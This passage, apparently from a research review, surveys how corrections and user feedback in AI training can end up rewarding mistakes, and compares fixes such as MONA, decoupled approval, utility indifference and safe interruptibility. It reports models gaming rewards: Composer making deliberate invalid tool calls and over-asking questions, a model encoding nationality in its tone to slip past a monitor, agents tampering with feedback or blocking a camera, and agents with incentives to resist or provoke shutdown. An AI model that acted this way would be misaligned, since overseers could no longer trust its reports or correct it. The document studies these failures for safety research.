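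Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had simple preferences, such as a student who didn't want homework answers to look machine-written. They counted the sessions the agent needed before its first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. When one agent served three users together, it needed 10.3 sessions on average with both scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Because the test measured the first reply, a model that gave a good answer only after a complaint would have failed.

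The judge can still score feedback wrongly because its instructions treat every request for a change as a sign of failure. If a user asks for a blue chart, gets one, then changes their mind and asks for red, the judge gives the agent a −1. An agent trained on many such cases might learn to guess what people will want later, or to avoid work that invites changes. The experiments weren't designed to detect either.

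Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a judge. They ask the model how likely each token of its reply would have been if it had already seen the user's next message. The change gives that token its advantage:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is a token of the reply, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes but adds an explanation, and the user objects to the extra words. If conditioning on the objection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, that word gets an advantage of +0.41. If it lowers the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.05, the first extra token gets −2.30,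 so training discourages the explanation but not the correct answer.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and it also improved on the other tests. A 4-billion-parameter version improved more on a test of general helpfulness, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. In these experiments, older models had written the replies that users were reacting to, so the models in training could not try out ways of drawing or avoiding complaints. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on a fixed set of real users' comments, and argues that training on live conversations would bring larger ones. Live training would also give a model the chance to influence the comments.

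### How noisy are the complaints?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how well a program can find feedback in ordinary conversations. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. The model's feedback labels were right 61% of the time, and it found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had found. Newer models would probably do better, but people also disagree about some messages. A request for more detail may be a complaint about the first answer or just the next question.

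Random errors of this kind weaken the training signal without reversing it. If a judge scores 60% of complaints as −1, mistakes 20% for praise and scores them +1, and gives the rest 0, the average is still −0.4. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A system that rewards praised responses would reward that compliance too.

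Even an accurately identified complaint may not help much. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. A reward model given the complaint scored the version informed by it higher only 48% of the time. Training on the informed versions improved results on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more realistic ones.

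### Avoiding complaints in live use

The best evidence from a live system comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, updates the model and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often.

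Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained such calls, so they produced no training update and could never bring a negative reward. Cursor says that Composer made the invalid calls "deliberately", but training could produce this behavior without any intention, because penalties on other failures could have shifted probability towards invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these calls as failures.

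Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking a question, like declining to answer, had no penalty, so it could score better than an edit that was likely to draw a complaint. If the model was still unsure on the next turn, asking again could score better for the same reason, and Cursor found that its reward never reversed this incentive. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward, much as the simulated car stopped moving when every takeover had a flat penalty.

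This makes Cursor's headline results harder to interpret. If a model avoids difficult edits, users will complain less and keep a larger share of the edits it does make, even if it hasn't become better at programming. Cursor monitored how often the model made edits and says it stabilised the rate, so avoidance is less likely to explain the whole improvement. However, the company didn't publish results for tasks of equal difficulty.

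Making fewer attempts can also be what users want. Cursor trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on live use as well, and the new version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, people would accept about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use and have far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

A rise in questions also doesn't always mean that a model is avoiding complaints. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that practised with simulated users who left out necessary details, so that it had to ask for them. It then began to ask questions in other conversations where it already had the details it needed. Its developers reduced the habit by penalising needless follow-ups and replies that asked for clarification instead of answering. The agent had apparently carried over a behaviour that was useful in one kind of task,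 without any complaint to avoid.

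## Which training designs keep correction from becoming a reward?

Cursor repaired its reward after noticing that Composer was avoiding risky edits. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this patching and points out that it works only if somebody notices the problem. Designers can also act in advance, with potential-based rewards, takeover penalties, masked errors or separate rewards for each attempt, but each of these suits a particular kind of task. More general designs target the incentive itself by keeping later rewards from reaching the mistake, making the agent indifferent to being corrected, or having it treat feedback as evidence about its goal.

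### Approving a step before its consequences arrive

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with everything that follows. MONA credits it only with

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, as Knox and Stone did to stop agents from looping for praise. Their agents had no foresight, but a MONA agent gets some from the overseer's approval.

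In the earlier driving example, drifting towards the edge of the road had a value of 0.81 because of the human's rescue two steps later, while staying in the lane had a value of 0.35. Under MONA, the reward for each action would be only the overseer's rating of it, say −1 for drifting and +1 for staying, whatever happened afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back a reward could reinforce earlier actions.

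In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. Both results held across ten runs.

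The second task was to judge loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but still conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply, but the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

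In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' released data, that ordinary training led to this cheat in 91.5% of attempts. With MONA, the agent cheated in 0% of attempts and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

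These tasks support this use of MONA only indirectly, because none of them has an overseer who rescues the agent after a mistake. But the mechanism is the same, since in each task ordinary training rewarded an early step for what it made possible later and MONA did not.

The main drawback of MONA is that an agent can learn a long-term plan only if the plan looks good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and patch those systems' mistakes.

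MONA also doesn't prevent the model from learning a bad step that earns a high reward by itself. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't help either when a penalised answer gets a positive advantage because the other answers in the group scored worse.

The approval also must not depend on what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen model decide on each rewritten loan application and using the score of that decision as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to it. A driving supervisor could make the same mistake by approving a drift because they think "I would have caught that." The rescue they predict would then reward the drift again.

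Approval in the camera task came from exact calculations, which real overseers don't have. Heath replaced them with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

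### Judging an action the agent did not take

Even a short-sighted agent can gain from a bad action if the action changes the overseer's judgement of it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, deal with this by drawing two actions from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, while the overseer judges the other, $k$. The update applies the overseer's score $\tilde d$ only to $k$:

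$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)$$

Suppose a good action deserves a score of 1 and a bad one deserves 0, but carrying out the bad action adds 10 to whatever score the overseer gives next. If the overseer judges the action that the agent took, the bad action gets 10 and the good one gets 1. Now suppose the overseer judges a separate action, and the agent carries out each action half the time. The extra 10 points arrive in half the cases, whichever action the overseer is judging:

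$$\text{good: } 1 + 5 = 6, \qquad \text{bad: } 0 + 5 = 5$$

The 5 points work like a baseline and cancel out on average, so training favours the good action. An overseer could get similar protection by approving every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for approval each time.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated building where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the agent's feedback score, so the agent could change its score by pushing the blocks.

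| Training | Attempts with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
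| Ordinary rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with short-sighted approval. An agent trained that way tampered with the blocks when it came across them on its way to the apples, but did not seek them out. Judging a separate action removed much of the remaining tampering. The last 6% was probably accidental, since an agent with nothing to gain from tampering disturbed the blocks just as often.

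The penalty for tampering changed how the agent tampered but did not reduce how often it did so. The penalty relied on a detector that had worked well on earlier agents and that also ended the attempt when it fired. The agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of attempts it tampered without setting off the detector.

Decoupled approval is demanding for the overseer, who has to judge actions without seeing their results. In this experiment, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Training took roughly 100 million steps, too many for people to provide the feedback.

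The guarantee also assumes that an action shifts every later score by the same amount. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user that flattery is helpful. The user will then rate flattery more highly than other replies, even when judging a message the chatbot never sent. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing", and their proof doesn't cover them.

### Making a stop worth as much as carrying on

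A designer can instead let later rewards count but set them so that the agent neither gains nor loses by being corrected. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this for an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, being stopped is worth 3, and $p$ is the probability that somebody stops it. Its expected value is

$$V = 10(1-p) + 3p = 10 - 7p$$

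Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it continues and 3 if it is stopped, and $p$ is the probability that it is stopped. Its expected score, $V$, is $10 - 7p$, so the agent does better by making a stop less likely, for example by hiding its mistakes or disabling the stop button. It would give up as much as 3.5 points to reduce $p$ from a half to zero. If being stopped is worth 12, $V$ becomes $10 + 2p$ and the agent does better by getting itself stopped. Soares and colleagues note that an agent that couldn't press the button itself might do harm on purpose so that its programmers would press it, much as a pupil might throw a book to get sent out of arithmetic. If being stopped is worth 10, $V$ is 10 whatever $p$ is, and the agent has no reason to influence $p$.

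The simulated car in HACO drove at the road boundary when it was trained without a penalty for human takeovers, and it did not move when the penalty was flat.

A fixed payment can also become wrong while the agent is working. If a lucky discovery raises the value of finishing to 20, a stop worth 10 is a loss again. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a payment that keeps up with the agent's prospects. They write $U_N$ for the agent's normal goal and $U_S$ for the goal of shutting down safely. After action $a$, a stopped agent receives an extra

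$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not stopped}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{stopped}; a]$$

In the example, this is 10 − 3 = 7 at first and 20 − 3 = 17 after the discovery. The method is called **utility indifference**.

Rewarding an agent for being stopped can have the side effect of giving it a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent's normal goal gives it 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. It would then go unstopped only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of not being stopped would be 10. The reward for being stopped would rise to match, and the agent would get 10 whichever way the coin landed.

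An indifferent agent therefore gains by arranging to be stopped whenever things go badly. If it can't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck so that its programmers will press the button. The indifference rule thus restores the incentive to provoke corrections that it was meant to remove. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about "what if" questions might fix this, but they didn't work one out.

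Their other objection is that the agent has no reason to keep itself stoppable. Suppose it writes software to control building machinery, and a little extra work would make the machines halt when somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent won't do that work, because the compensating reward makes up for whatever it would lose if the shutdown went badly. They concluded that no known rule met all their requirements.

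*Corrigibility* treats a strong wish to be stopped as a danger, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends it as a safety feature. If an agent that wants above all to be shut down gains access to its own off-switch, it will press it and do nothing worse. The paper argues that the risk of such an agent manipulating people into stopping it is less serious than it looks. That argument might hold for a last-resort shutdown, but it is much less attractive for everyday corrections, because an agent that seeks corrections has to keep making mistakes to get them.

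All of this is theory about an ideal agent that calculates expected values correctly. A trained model may behave differently, and Soares and colleagues ran no experiments.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes changing what the agent learns from a correction instead of compensating the agent with reward. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, carrying boxes is then worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting them, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from carrying boxes.

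They call an agent **safely interruptible** if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own choices, not as a fact about the world. Whether an algorithm then ignores interruptions depends on how it values the next step. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the value of an action towards these targets:

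$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best next action, even if the operator forced a different one. Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, so the operator's interventions affect its estimates of how good a situation is. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

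Suppose a car drifts to the edge of the road. It would crash if left alone, an outcome worth 0, but an operator always steers it back, an outcome worth 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ordinary Sarsa assigns the drift a value of 7.2. The modified version assigns it 0 until the car has learned to steer back by itself.

Orseau and Armstrong proved their results for environments with a finite number of situations. Their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action and the operator to leave it some chance to act for itself, though that chance can shrink towards zero. They also assumed the reward function was already correct.

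HACO shows why the last assumption matters. In its formula, the next action also came from the agent's own policy, but there was no separate reward for driving well, which is probably why the rescue could still raise the value of the drift that preceded it.

The proofs also apply only when the operator intervenes through the agent's own controls. If a person picks up a part that the robot can't reach, or tells a model an answer it couldn't have found, the benefit comes from outside the agent, and even Q-learning will include it in its value estimates. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Those methods include the policy gradients that developers use to train language models.

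Neutrality is hard to test for because a model can score well by misunderstanding the test. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a standard test of safe interruptibility into text and gave it to language models without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure of safety, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked straight into the tile and, after being shut down, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". An observer who saw only its movements might have thought it accepted or even liked interruptions.

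### Preventing an agent from choosing its own goal

The learners that Ho and colleagues preferred treated praise and scolding as evidence about what the teacher wanted, so they gained nothing by collecting either. But a cleverer agent of this kind can steer itself towards an easy goal if its actions affect what evidence it receives.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first parent's answer. The reward is 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor, because banking is easier in this example. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother.

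Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process **riggable** if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to learn. The process is **unriggable** if this expectation is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h] = \text{the same for all } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the agent did and saw, and $R$ is the reward function that it learns.

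An unriggable learning process can still let an agent gain by changing its goals. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its own side to lose. White and black are each still the desired winner half the time, so the expected reward function is unchanged. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter condition, **uninfluenceable** learning, in which the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change.

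A small grid version of the career example had money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. While it stayed uncertain, the money counted for half its full value of 10, so taking it in one move earned 4.9. By the parents' standard, that move earned −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When only the mother would say "banker", the agent walked to her and back before taking the money, although it could predict her answer. The detour reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5 but allowed the money to count in full.

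An assistant that learns its goal from complaints could likewise avoid situations where a user would give it a harder task, or provoke complaints that lead to an easier one. Treating feedback as evidence about its goal removes the reward for being scolded, but the assistant still benefits from being given an easier goal.

The remedy is to define the goal by what people would have said if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a note in an envelope. An agent told to follow whatever the note says in an hour can write the note itself. An agent told to follow what the note said an hour ago can't influence it. An agent told to follow what the note would have said if nobody had switched the agent on can't influence that either, even if it writes a note of its own. On the grid, the researchers defined the goal as whatever the mother would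 say if the agent went straight to her. The agent then stopped both avoiding questions and asking pointless ones.

Designs that keep correction from becoming a reward are less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An overseer who wants to correct an agent's goal as problems arise must therefore accept some risk that the agent will influence those corrections. Otherwise, the designer must decide in advance what counts as asking, whom to ask and which answers to believe.

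### A functional analysis for models

A developer who uses one of these designs has to guess how the correction pays off. Clinicians test before they treat, and a developer could do the same by training four copies of a model with the same starting parameters, tasks and main reward:

| Copy | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Corrections after errors | Every error brings a correction, with any score or help that normally comes with it |
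| Random corrections | The model gets the same number of corrections, at random points |
| Neutral text | Every error brings irrelevant text of the same length |
| None | Nothing follows an error |

The developer then gives each copy new tasks and compares how often the first attempt is wrong. Testing without corrections shows what the copies have learned to do alone, and testing with corrections shows whether the errors depend on someone being there to respond. These invented error rates show how to read the results:

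| After errors | Random | Neutral text | None | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Corrections reinforce the errors they follow |
| 18% | 18% | 10% | 10% | Corrections cause errors wherever they occur |
| 18% | 10% | 18% | 10% | Any text after an error has this effect |
| 4% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Corrections work as intended |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Corrections make no difference |

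Random corrections will sometimes criticise right answers, so if the copy trained in the random condition makes more errors, it may simply have learned to abandon right answers. With 1,000 test tasks per copy and an error rate of 10%, the difference between two copies' error rates has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a small difference could be due to chance. Training runs also vary, so the developer needs several copies in each condition.

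The first pattern would show that corrections reinforce errors, but not which part of the correction does so. To find out, the developer could remove one part at a time, for instance by dropping the score but keeping the help, or by masking the text. If errors fall when the help stops and rise again when it returns, the help was maintaining them. Behaviour analysts call this a reversal design. The test can fail if the model already makes the mistake nearly every time, because policy-gradient updates are then weak.

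Several published experiments contain part of this design. Farquhar and colleagues kept the rewards the same and changed only how far back they were credited to earlier actions, which isolates the effect of later consequences. Uesato and colleagues isolated the effect of judging the action taken. Jiang and colleagues changed which reward a first answer received. Wang, An and colleagues used neutral text of equal length as a control, but inserted it into an already trained model's attempts rather than training on it. None of these experiments had a group that received the same corrections at random.

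An accident in the loan experiment shows why such controls are useful. Farquhar and colleagues once mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. Anyone who had seen only the normal run would probably have attributed the model's silence to the penalty, which had very little effect.

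### Clinical remedies in training

If the analysis shows that corrections reinforce errors, the clinical treatments suggest what to try, though their success with children is no evidence that they will work on models.

Extinction, which withholds the reinforcer, has the closest counterpart in model training. Developers can keep the reward for a recovery from also reinforcing the mistake that came before it. Fang and colleagues did this by giving credit only for the steps a robot took after the last takeover. Extinction is risky in the clinic because the behavior can temporarily increase, which is called an extinction burst, but the update rule gives no reason to expect one in training.

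Functional communication training would mean letting the agent ask for help and making that pay better than a mistake. In the earlier robot example, finishing alone in 50 steps was worth 0.36, and making a mistake and finishing with help in 80 steps was worth 0.20. If asking for help lets the robot finish in 70 steps, it is worth

$$0.98^{70} \approx 0.24$$

A robot should then ask for help when it can't finish alone, and otherwise carry on. The balance between asking and continuing is easy to get wrong, as Cursor found with Composer's clarifying questions.

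Noncontingent reinforcement would mean giving help on a schedule, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. If the help adds the same amount to the return of every action, subtracting the baseline cancels it and no action gains an advantage. But a driving supervisor has to take over whenever the car is leaving the road, so takeovers can't follow a schedule. The method suits hints and worked examples better than rescues. Even with hints and examples, the developer would have to reduce the help gradually, as clinicians do with attention, so that the model learns to manage without it.
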